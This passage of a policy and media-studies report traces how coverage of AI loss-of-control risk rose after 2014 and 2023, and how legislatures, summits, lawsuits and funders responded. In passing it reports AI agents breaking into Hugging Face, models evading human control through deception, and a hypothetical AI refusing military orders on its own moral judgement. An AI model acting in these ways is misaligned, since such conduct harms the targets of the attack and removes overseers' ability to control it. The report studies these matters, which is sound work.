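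The years after 2015 are a bigger problem for this explanation. AI improved greatly between 2015 and 2020, yet the share of AI articles with "killer robots" language fell. Coverage of existential risk may also have peaked in 2023, although the models kept getting better. The explanation could still hold if coverage depends on how surprising an advance is. ChatGPT was the first powerful language model that millions of people tried for themselves, and a better model a year later was less surprising.

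### Celebrity

Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 support a different explanation, that public statements by experts drove the change. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman (2020) found that people who linked AI with risk mostly had existential risk in mind, and that this idea became popular after the last quarter of 2014. They attributed the change to experts because no actual disaster had caused it. The dates match closely, since Elon Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" in October 2014 and Stephen Hawking gave his warning that December.

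The pattern was similar in France. In nine national newspapers, the risks of AI became a prominent theme in 2015, after Musk, Hawking and many AI researchers signed the open letter on autonomous weapons.

A few people get much of the attention in AI news. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) found that 12% of the AI articles in six British news outlets over eight months mentioned Musk. Ryazanov and colleagues cite research showing that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in thirty years of American and British coverage. Their own study found that AI articles relied more on experts and leaders after ChatGPT's release. When the press relies on so few people, it is big news when one or two of them change their minds, as Hinton did in 2023.

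The example of Bill Joy weakens this explanation. He was also a technology executive, but his warning in 2000 faded from AI coverage. Musk and Hawking were more famous than Joy, which may account for some of the difference, and AI was much less capable in 2000.

Within two months of Hawking's interview, the Future of Life Institute had held a conference, published an open letter and announced $10 million from Musk for research, which gave reporters new reasons to return to the subject. No comparable organisation had followed Joy's call to give up dangerous research with a similar series of events.

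### Donors and campaign groups

Critics of the warnings emphasise such organisations more than famous names. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who studies media coverage of technology, makes this argument in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She traces the warnings to two overlapping movements. Effective altruism tries to direct money and effort where they will do the most good, and many of its supporters think even a small chance of human extinction justifies a lot of spending. The rationality movement, which tries to improve how people reason, grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the online forum LessWrong.

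Weiss-Blatt argues that three donors made possible hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. They are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who later went to prison for fraud. She complains that reporters quoted the warnings but rarely mentioned the movements or the money behind them. The Future of Life Institute, for example, received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021, two years before it organised the pause letter.

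She also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. In November 2024 he wrote that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of five leading AI companies. He added that the forum had influenced Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which in turn had strongly influenced Musk. Habryka has an obvious reason to exaggerate, but Musk did publicly recommend the book two months before he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. So if celebrities changed the discussion in 2014, they did so partly because of earlier work by people in and around these movements.

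Some of the money went to journalism:

- Open Philanthropy, the foundation that manages the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recommended $575,000 for the Tarbell Fellowship, a one-year programme for early-career journalists who want to cover AI and other new technologies. It listed the grant under its work on reducing global catastrophic risks.
- In August 2023 the same foundation recommended $288,000 for an AI Safety Communications Centre that connects journalists with AI safety experts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation*.
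- Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) records $150,000 for grants to established journalists who report on "current & future harms from AI", including the inner workings of AI companies and their lobbying.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's fellowship became controversial in late 2025, after NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. OpenAI complained to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter. One of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, was among the groups in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed the complaint and reported that NBC had quietly added a disclosure. *Time* had taken four Tarbell fellows over several years, and Bloomberg, The Verge, the *Los Angeles Times* and The Information had also taken some.

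The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accused the donors of paying to place reporters who then amplified the donors' concerns. The centre replied that it never directs coverage, and people at several of the newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervised the fellows. Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some positive about AI and others critical of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. He still advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by a group with a point of view.

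NBC should have disclosed the connection from the start, but a conflict of interest is not evidence that the money changed what people read about losing control of AI. The disputed article was about a company's treatment of its critics, a subject any business reporter might have pursued. Nobody seems to have compared the fellows' articles with those of their colleagues.

Journalism grants are also an unlikely cause of the 2023 burst, given their dates. Tarbell began in 2022 with a programme for beginners. The communications centre got its grant three months after the extinction statement, and the institute's reporting grants came later. This money came too late to have started the coverage, though it could have helped sustain it.

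Campaigns explain the timing better, because the open letters of 2015 and 2023 both produced coverage immediately. But money and organisation had not been enough on their own. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and for years afterwards *The New York Times* rarely discussed loss of control. In the year from July 2021, when the Future of Life Institute had recently become wealthy, only a few AI articles in three leading American newspapers mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The campaigners needed ChatGPT, or something like it, to get much attention from reporters.

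Editors also had commercial reasons to run frightening stories, as Weiss-Blatt's examples show. A *Guardian* writer said his article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as the one on best cases. Microsoft's Kevin Scott called the conversation with Bing one of the most-read stories in *New York Times* history. Readers' appetite for bad news is much older than AI, so it can make a burst of coverage bigger but can't explain its timing.

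### Whether researchers reached the worry independently

Defenders of the warnings reply that leading researchers came to the same conclusion without help from campaigners. Krakovna (2015) made an early version of this argument in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*. She thought the media focused too much on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, and pointed readers to a list of eminent AI researchers who were also worried.

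The list is weak evidence of independence. Its compiler, the blogger Scott Alexander, included only researchers who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or the near-term arrival of superintelligence, so it can show that worried experts existed but not that they were common. The reply also came from inside the network that the critics were describing, since Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Weiss-Blatt counts Alexander among the rationality movement's leading figures.

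Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to worry about the risks of AI even though they were famous for building the technology and had reason to defend their life's work. Bengio first took the argument about risk seriously because of a book by another computer scientist, and later came to see it as urgent because of ChatGPT.

Even so, "independently" is a little too strong. In 2023 he began to read more about AI safety, which persuaded him that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Donors linked to effective altruism had put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI safety research. They may have helped fund work that convinced him, though that is different from paying for his opinion.

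The most famous people who worry about AI also have different priorities from most AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers worldwide who had published AI papers, conducted in June and July 2024. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were each more common answers. One researcher wrote of worrying about how people would use machines much stupider than HAL, rather than about a rogue machine like HAL.

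These results make it hard to argue that the press was simply passing on researchers' main concern. Reporters gave the most attention to a worry that few researchers put first, and the fame of the people who held it is a likely reason. The results don't show that most researchers reject the warnings, because someone who saw extinction as a serious danger but fraud as a more pressing one would have named fraud. The final sample was also only about 4% of the people invited, and those who replied may differ from those who didn't.

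### Company interest

Some people suspect that talk of runaway superintelligence works as advertising for AI companies, since a product that might end the world would have to be very powerful. If so, the companies had reason to welcome the change in coverage.

Companies have a great deal of influence over AI news. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) examined six British outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. The outlets presented AI as an answer to problems ranging from cancer to coffee delivery, and seldom questioned whether it was the best answer. A later Reuters Institute review describes similar research in Canada, where the established media covered AI mainly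 as business news and quoted very few critics.

Powerful institutions also led French coverage, but the state shared the lead with companies. The number of AI articles in the nine national newspapers reached a new high in 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy. Between 2016 and 2019, the coverage most often mentioned large technology companies, French and European politicians, carmakers, and defence and aerospace firms. On Twitter, the largest group of people who discussed AI shared technology and business news.

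Criticism became more prominent in the French press from 2019, when the city of Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival. After that, left-leaning newspapers wrote more about surveillance and civil liberties, while right-leaning ones wrote more about innovation and the economy. The criticism challenged the companies' portrayal of AI, but it was about what the police might do with a working system, so it belongs with other concerns about harm.

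In all this research, industry sources usually promoted AI's benefits. Company interest therefore explains well why there was so much AI news and why so much of it was positive. It also fits the case of ChatGPT, since online coverage took off only when Microsoft, Google and other companies announced their own plans. But company interest does not explain well why there were stories about losing control of AI.

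The best evidence on the other side is the extinction statement of May 2023, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. They may have signed it to look responsible or to make their products sound powerful, but they may also have believed the statement, as Habryka's claim about LessWrong's influence would suggest.

Other evidence suggests that companies did not generally want this kind of coverage. Bruinsma and colleagues found that, of eleven opinion articles on long-term risk in Sweden, eight were written solely by academics and one solely by authors from industry. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, mentions powerful lobbies that oppose regulation, and fear of AI is an argument for regulation. Tani reports that by late 2025 OpenAI and its allies were trying to make news coverage of the industry less bleak. A company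 might reasonably want investors, but not legislators, to hear talk of powerful AI.

AI companies fund news organisations too. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reports that the two companies promised $5 million in grants and $5 million in software credits to large local newspapers and broadcasters in the United States. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports another commitment by OpenAI, to the American Journalism Project, which supports non-profit local newsrooms.

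Either sum is several times larger than the total of the three Tarbell and communications grants, about $1 million. Neither side's list is complete, however, and the purposes differ. The companies mostly pay for newsrooms to use AI in fundraising, translation and other work, while the safety donors pay people to report on AI. The companies' money could still make an editor slower to criticise them, so it deserves the same disclosure that OpenAI wanted from NBC.

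### Exhaustion

Reporters may have grown tired of asking whether machines can think. No well-known figure champions this explanation, but the history makes it appealing. After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, many people decided that chess had never required thought. When the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, rebuttals appeared within days. An editor who remembered these episodes could reasonably have expected that the next clever machine wouldn't settle the question either. A story about control is more likely to reach a clear conclusion, because an AI system can visibly break a rule.

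Bengio's essay offers some support. In early 2023 he realised that the best AI systems were "essentially passing the Turing test". Daniel Dennett had written in 1991 that a program that could pass the full version of the test would be a thinking thing. Bengio mentions the achievement only as a sign that human-level AI might be close, then asks whether anyone could control it.

The dates fit poorly with the idea that people had tired of asking whether machines have minds. If they had tired of it after 1997, or even after 2014, Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient should not have been worldwide news in 2022. Anthis and colleagues still found the "mind" of AI to be one of three main debates in their study of 2018 to 2024, although much of it was about tools and companions. An unanswerable question can also stay interesting for a very long time, since people can ask it again about every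 new machine.

Exhaustion also can't explain why worry about control in particular would replace the older question. Stories about jobs, bias and profits could have filled the same space, and in most counts they filled more of it than stories about control did.

### What would separate the explanations

The most believable account combines several of these explanations, differently for each burst. In 2014, Bostrom's book supplied an argument that people around LessWrong had helped to develop. Musk and Hawking made the subject famous, and the Future of Life Institute kept it in the news for some months. Better technology mattered mainly because it made researchers more willing to listen. Technology mattered much more in 2023. ChatGPT alarmed researchers who were already famous, campaign groups gave them statements to sign, and companies' product launches had made AI a daily subject.

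Donor funding and advances in AI capability can both be part of the explanation. Donors did not manufacture the worry, since it took ChatGPT to convince Bengio. Capability was not enough by itself either, because coverage fell back after 2015.

Researchers could test the combined account by recording what prompted each story about control, such as a technical result, an accident, a famous person's remark, a campaign group's letter or a company announcement. They could also record whom the reporter quoted and who paid the reporter. To measure the effect of the Tarbell Fellowship, they could compare a newsroom's AI coverage before, during and after a fellow's stay with coverage at similar newsrooms without one. The influence of companies' interests is harder to test from articles, because a warning can be both sincere and useful to the person who gives it. Internal company documents would be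 more informative.

The order of events is the most important evidence on whether reporters tired of writing about machine minds. If the share of stories about machine minds fell well before stories about control increased, reporters may have lost interest in the subject first. If both changes came at once, stories about control probably displaced those about machine minds. If the share never fell, there is no decline to explain.

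The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a newer test of whether capability or publicity did more to change the discussion, because it became news without a celebrity's warning or an open letter. If capability mattered more, the share of AI coverage about control should have stayed higher in the following months, as agents became more powerful and more companies used them. Publicity would seem the stronger cause if that share dropped within weeks and recovered only when a celebrity spoke or a campaign group published another statement.

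## What the change did to government attention

The warnings that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking gave in 2014 reached the White House within two years but changed little there. In October 2016 a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee described machines that improve themselves until people can no longer control them, and noted that "some influential industry leaders" had recently voiced such fears. It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the right steps were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems it could already see, and pay for research on the rest. The White House's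 other big AI report that year, published in December, was about automation and jobs.

Governments have paid far more attention to AI since then. It is harder to tell how much of that attention went to control.

### Counts of AI in legislatures

The US Congress was already discussing AI much more before ChatGPT. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), from Stanford University, counted more than three times as many mentions of AI in legislation, committee reports and research briefings from the Congress of 2019 to 2021 as from the one before. Fear of losing control is an unlikely cause, since "killer robots" language was becoming rarer in AI news. Rivalry with other countries is more likely, because competition was the most common of the four frames that Imbrie and colleagues counted in 2020.

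Government attention to AI rose most steeply in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts 131 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI that year, up from 18 in 2022, and there were still 102 in 2025. Across the 75 countries covered by an earlier edition, mentions of AI in legislative proceedings grew more than ninefold between 2016 and 2024.

While these figures measure volume, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) measures the share of parliamentary speeches that mention AI or related technologies. Across 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments, that share rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. Much of the added attention went to work, which featured in 18% of the AI speeches at the start of the period and 34% at the end. Of the responses proposed by speakers on AI and work, 55% were for adoption and investment and 22%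 were for regulation or restriction. Only the radical left clearly preferred restriction.

None of these counts separates loss of control from other harms. Neither does *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025), which tested a method of sorting text on 133 European Parliament debates from 2000 to 2023. Its categories include "AI Risks" and "AI Concerns", but nothing narrower.

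*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) does separate them. The study used a language model to check each of 684 federal documents about AI for 24 kinds of risk. The documents date from January 2020 to January 2026 and include bills that never passed. The table shows some of the results.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all documents | Documents with detailed measures |
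|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Unreliable AI | 261 | 38.2% | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 19.0% | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| AI that pursues its own goals against people's | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 |
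| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The row on AI that pursues its own goals is the closest to the question of control. Its 5.6% share is similar to the 7.2% of news articles on AI harms that mentioned existential risk, though the two studies define their categories differently. The news and federal documents differ strikingly on jobs. Lost jobs helped make societal harm the largest category in the news, but federal documents mentioned inequality and worse jobs slightly less often than AI with its own goals. Officials wrote most about security and reliability, subjects for which agencies already had rules and staff.

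In six years of federal documents about AI, the researchers found none that discussed whether an AI system might deserve moral consideration (last row).

The figures are approximate. MIT's *Risk Subdomain*, which describes the larger project behind the study, warns that the language model tended to find risks in documents that merely used the language of governance. The study also counts a bill the same as a signed law, and it gives no yearly figures that would show whether mentions of control jumped in 2023.

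*What Washington Says About AGI*, a rougher survey published as a blog post in January 2026, used AI models to collect and score the public statements of every member of Congress. The models found nothing substantial on AI from 151 members, and only about 20 who seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously. Of the 21 members listed, seven mainly feared losing a race to China. The writer admits that the scores are noisy, and members may have worries they don't mention in public. Still, the result suggests that three years of warnings had persuaded only a few members to talk about very powerful AI, and that some of those wanted to build it faster.

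### Leaders who quoted the warnings

The control question came up in the Senate on 16 May 2023, two weeks after Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became news, but within minutes the discussion moved to employment and then to harm in general. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was testifying before a subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said that his industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways.

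In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied this hearing and the next five. Two of the six were about journalism and election deepfakes, and by one of her counts ten of sixteen witnesses came from the technology industry. The witnesses also included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter. At the second hearing, Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach argues that senators had accepted the industry's view of AI as inevitable, and so would not consider slowing it down.

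In September 2023 the senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that companies should need a licence to develop the most advanced models. This would have placed a real limit on those companies, but Congress did not pass it. The warnings about AI risk had changed what these two senators were willing to propose, but had not convinced a majority of Congress.

European leaders quoted the warnings more directly. On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence on "the risk of extinction from AI" in her annual speech to the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) treats this as a sign that talk of catastrophe was already shaping policy. The speech shows that the statement had reached the top of the Commission within four months. But von der Leyen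 may have quoted it to support an existing plan, since she also used the speech to promote an AI law that the Commission had proposed two years earlier.

Britain is a better test because its government changed course. On 29 March 2023 it published a white paper subtitled "a pro-innovation approach", which proposed no new AI law or regulator. On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October he said that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the extinction statement as evidence, but added that people shouldn't lose sleep over the risk.

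Even here, the statement may not have been the cause. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, before it appeared. He also wanted Britain to be a centre of the AI industry, and a summit served that aim. The warnings most plausibly decided the summit's subject, since a government that wanted attention for its AI industry could have held a conference on investment.

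President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. It required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. The dangers that brought a model under these rules included "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The order also dealt with civil rights, privacy, workers and fake content. It did not cite the pause letter or the extinction statement. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself, heard cloned voices and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. That mixture of deepfakes and a film villain resembles newspaper coverage of AI over the previous decade.

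The summit opened two days later at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They named two sources of such harm, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In 2016 the White House committee had thought the same worry should barely affect policy.

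The warnings continued to come up in Washington. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes one American policymaker who named Hinton and said of the end of humanity, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that." In 2024, eight years after the White House had recommended research, a bipartisan group of four senators asked for an assessment of how likely artificial general intelligence was and how large its risks would be.

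### A law that came before the surge

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, the largest AI law of the period, in April 2021, when few newspapers were writing about loss of control. The Act was therefore not a result of the warnings of 2023. The proposal dealt with particular uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and policing, and was mainly a response to what this report calls other harms.

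The 2021 text of the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. EU governments agreed to cover such systems in early December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release and before the pause letter. When negotiators settled the law a year later, they added stricter duties for the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". The warnings may have influenced this addition, since the Act's introductory text explains such risks partly in the words of the Bletchley declaration, including the phrase about unintended issues of control.

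The path from public warnings to law is unusually clear. Researchers and executives warned about AI in the spring, a summit on AI safety followed in the autumn, and wording diplomats used at the summit entered European law. But the effect was limited. The first parts of the Act to apply, in February 2025, banned uses such as certain kinds of predictive policing and emotion recognition.

### The turn towards growth and security

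Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order intended to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. At a summit in Paris in February, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries endorsed. The organisers had replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name, and Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. France used the summit to promote investment in data centres.

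Britain's new Labour government moved in the same direction. That month it changed the name of its AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had founded at the time of the Bletchley summit, to the AI Security Institute. In a written answer in July 2025, the technology minister Feryal Clark described a security strategy that would build national AI capacity, speed up adoption and study the security risks.

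In Pew's surveys, Americans' concern about AI held steady between 2024 and 2025. Worldwide, nervousness about AI rose in 2025, though optimism did too, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Three governments still relaxed at the same time, so public worry was probably not driving policy.

This is consistent with agenda-setting theory, because AI remained near the top of all three governments' agendas even as their policies changed. The governments now discussed it mainly as a source of growth and an area of competition with China. Bareis and colleagues argue that the ties between Trump, Vance and technology billionaires such as Musk helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. Their argument fits poorly with the events of early 2025, when the administration's first major step on AI was to cancel the order that had mentioned evading human control.

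Members of Parliament and Congress kept raising AI risk. At a House hearing in June 2025, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, the Democrat Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems. The Republican Dusty Johnson thought the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. In Britain, a House of Lords Library briefing for peers included a section on autonomous AI and loss of control.

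British ministers acknowledged the danger without promising a law. In a written answer of 17 December 2025, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan accepted that models might behave in unintended ways that could lead to loss of control. The following month, when a peer asked about superintelligence, the government replied that people still disagreed about its definition and "whether it is achievable" (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In May 2026 Narayan described the government's approach as expertise in the Security Institute, an industry that checks AI systems, and regulation of how people use them. An MP then cited the warnings of scientists and Nobel laureates about existential risk.

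### Bills, lawsuits and summits in 2026

California went further than Washington or London. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, had helped to draft. It would have required safety tests and made companies liable for certain disasters. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes mass harm caused by a model evading the control of its developer or user.

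One bill in Congress shows how warnings and events worked together. In a speech in the *Congressional Record* (2026) for 25 February, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont focused on the jobs that AI might destroy, though the January survey had already listed him among the members most worried about AI safety. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the months that followed. On 3 September, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, which made him the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He pointed to employees of AI companies who had spoken publicly about the danger, and said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that even the people who make AI concede it may endanger humanity.

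Other members became interested too. In April, before the break-in, a House roundtable had covered fears of "destruction", pornographic deepfakes, and federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that one Republican worried about an AI system that might, for "moral" reasons, stop American forces from killing. That is also a control problem, though an unusual one, because the machine would be disobeying out of something like a conscience. By September, members of both parties were floating proposals out of concern that developers were losing control of their models. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) traces that concern to the recent cyber incidents.

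The dispute reached the courts on 12 November, when Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, including some signed in 2023.

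Four days later California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026), the state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This claim should be easier to argue because it doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence. In October eight states had also sued OpenAI, over claims that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

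Diplomats also returned to the subject. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while in the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The dialogue is not a treaty, but it is a change from less than two years earlier, when Vance did not want to discuss safety at all.

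China was also planning its own laws. On 3 November its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. These sources don't show whether Western news coverage influenced Chinese officials, who had their own reasons to want technology under control.

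### Whether the news or the government moved first

In France, President Emmanuel Macron's 2018 AI strategy set off a burst of newspaper articles. Some of the *Wall Street Journal* articles in Shen's count were about the AI Act and American executive orders. Every hearing, summit or law gives reporters something to write about, so a chart showing coverage and legislation rising together doesn't establish which caused the other.

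In 2026, OpenAI's disclosure produced headlines within a day and proposals in Congress within weeks, and each would probably have happened without the other. The same may be true of much of the rise in attention in 2023, when ChatGPT gave reporters and legislators a reason to take an interest in AI at about the same time.

The case that press coverage led policy is strongest for Britain between March and June 2023. But politicians could also hear the warnings directly. Sunak met the company heads, and US senators met Bengio and Russell. In October 2024 the European Commission appointed Bengio to help lead the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The open letters may have affected officials mainly by showing them how many eminent people were worried and whom to invite. Interviews with the officials who planned the Bletchley summit, or their emails from May 2023, would be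 better evidence of what influenced them than any count of articles.

### Whether extinction crowded out present harms

Experiments have found little sign that extinction stories make readers care less about bias or lost jobs. Critics make a separate argument about legislators, who they say have limited time and spent too much of it on distant dangers. Bareis and colleagues report this criticism of SB 1047, a bill concerned with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Kamala Harris, then the vice president, made a related point in London on the day the Bletchley summit opened, when she asked whether it isn't existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm causes him to lose his health insurance.

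SB 1047 is a good example for the critics, because it occupied California's legislature and the national press for much of 2024. But in the month before Newsom vetoed it, he signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including some on deepfakes and election deception. American states passed 150 AI laws in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020, according to Stanford HAI. Many of the prominent ones concern present harms, such as chatbots that offer mental health advice. The one prominent federal law from these years, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also seems unlikely that extinction dominated federal policy, since privacy appeared in almost five times as many documents as AI with its own goals, according to the figures from Hung and colleagues.

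*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites an essay in which Erich Grunewald similarly argued that attention to existential risk had probably not distracted people from current harms, partly because the policies adopted after the warnings addressed both.

Counts of laws can't show whether concern about extinction drew attention away from present harms, because they leave out the bills that nobody had time to write. But where protections against present harms did fail, that concern was usually not the cause. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in hiring, housing and medical care, then postponed it to mid-2026 while legislators considered revisions. Texas dropped most duties on private companies from its AI law before passing it. When Britain renamed its AI institute, the government said the institute would no longer work on bias, so that it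 could concentrate on crime and national security. Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed both the reporting rules for powerful models and the measures on civil rights, which his administration thought got in the way of growth.

### Fellows and lobbyists

Some critics think money explains why governments took up the control question. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies and pays many of their salaries. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also supported the Tarbell journalism fellowship. The critics Politico quoted feared that the fellows would steer policy towards distant risks and towards rules that suited the leading AI companies. Horizon replied that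 it chose fellows for their expertise, did not direct their work and took no position on existential risk.

In December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had helped draft parts of Biden's executive order. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. This link is closer than any that critics of the journalism grants have found, because it connects a donor's grantee to the text of a policy. But it doesn't show that the donor chose the policy. RAND has advised American governments on security since the 1940s, and a White House that wanted rules for powerful models would have needed technical help from someone.

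Campaign groups in Britain are more open about their role. According to Westminster Brief's *AI Safety*, the member who opened a Commons debate on AI safety thanked PauseAI for help with preparation. PauseAI wants to halt development of the most powerful models. Another group, ControlAI, drafted a bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills like this very rarely become law.

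AI companies gained more access to lawmakers. Industry supplied 13% of the witnesses at congressional AI hearings in 2017 and 2018 and 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, while the academic share fell from 26% to 15%. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for regulation, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in early 2026.

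## What the change did to research funding

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. In August 2026 alone, one foundation committed $352 million to AI safety and closely related work. Losing control of AI had become a much more familiar news subject between those dates, and the coverage may have brought in the money.

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems reliable, controllable and aligned with human intentions. Funders rarely report spending on it separately, and their totals often include policy work, computer security or training for newcomers. They also announce money at different stages. A company may promise a sum over five years, while a foundation may count a grant on approval, before paying any of it. In the table, the figures for the British taskforce and the two company funds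 come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a forum post updated in January 2025. Most of the others come from the funders themselves.

| Date | Who provided the money | Amount | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk, to the Future of Life Institute | $10 million | Gift, with $6 million for a first round of grants over three years |
| Mid-2015 | Open Philanthropy, to the same round | $1.2 million | Grant |
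| February 2023 | US National Science Foundation, with Open Philanthropy | $20 million | Plan for two years, with $10.9 million in awards that October |
| April 2023 | British government, to its Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million | Announced budget, not all for research |
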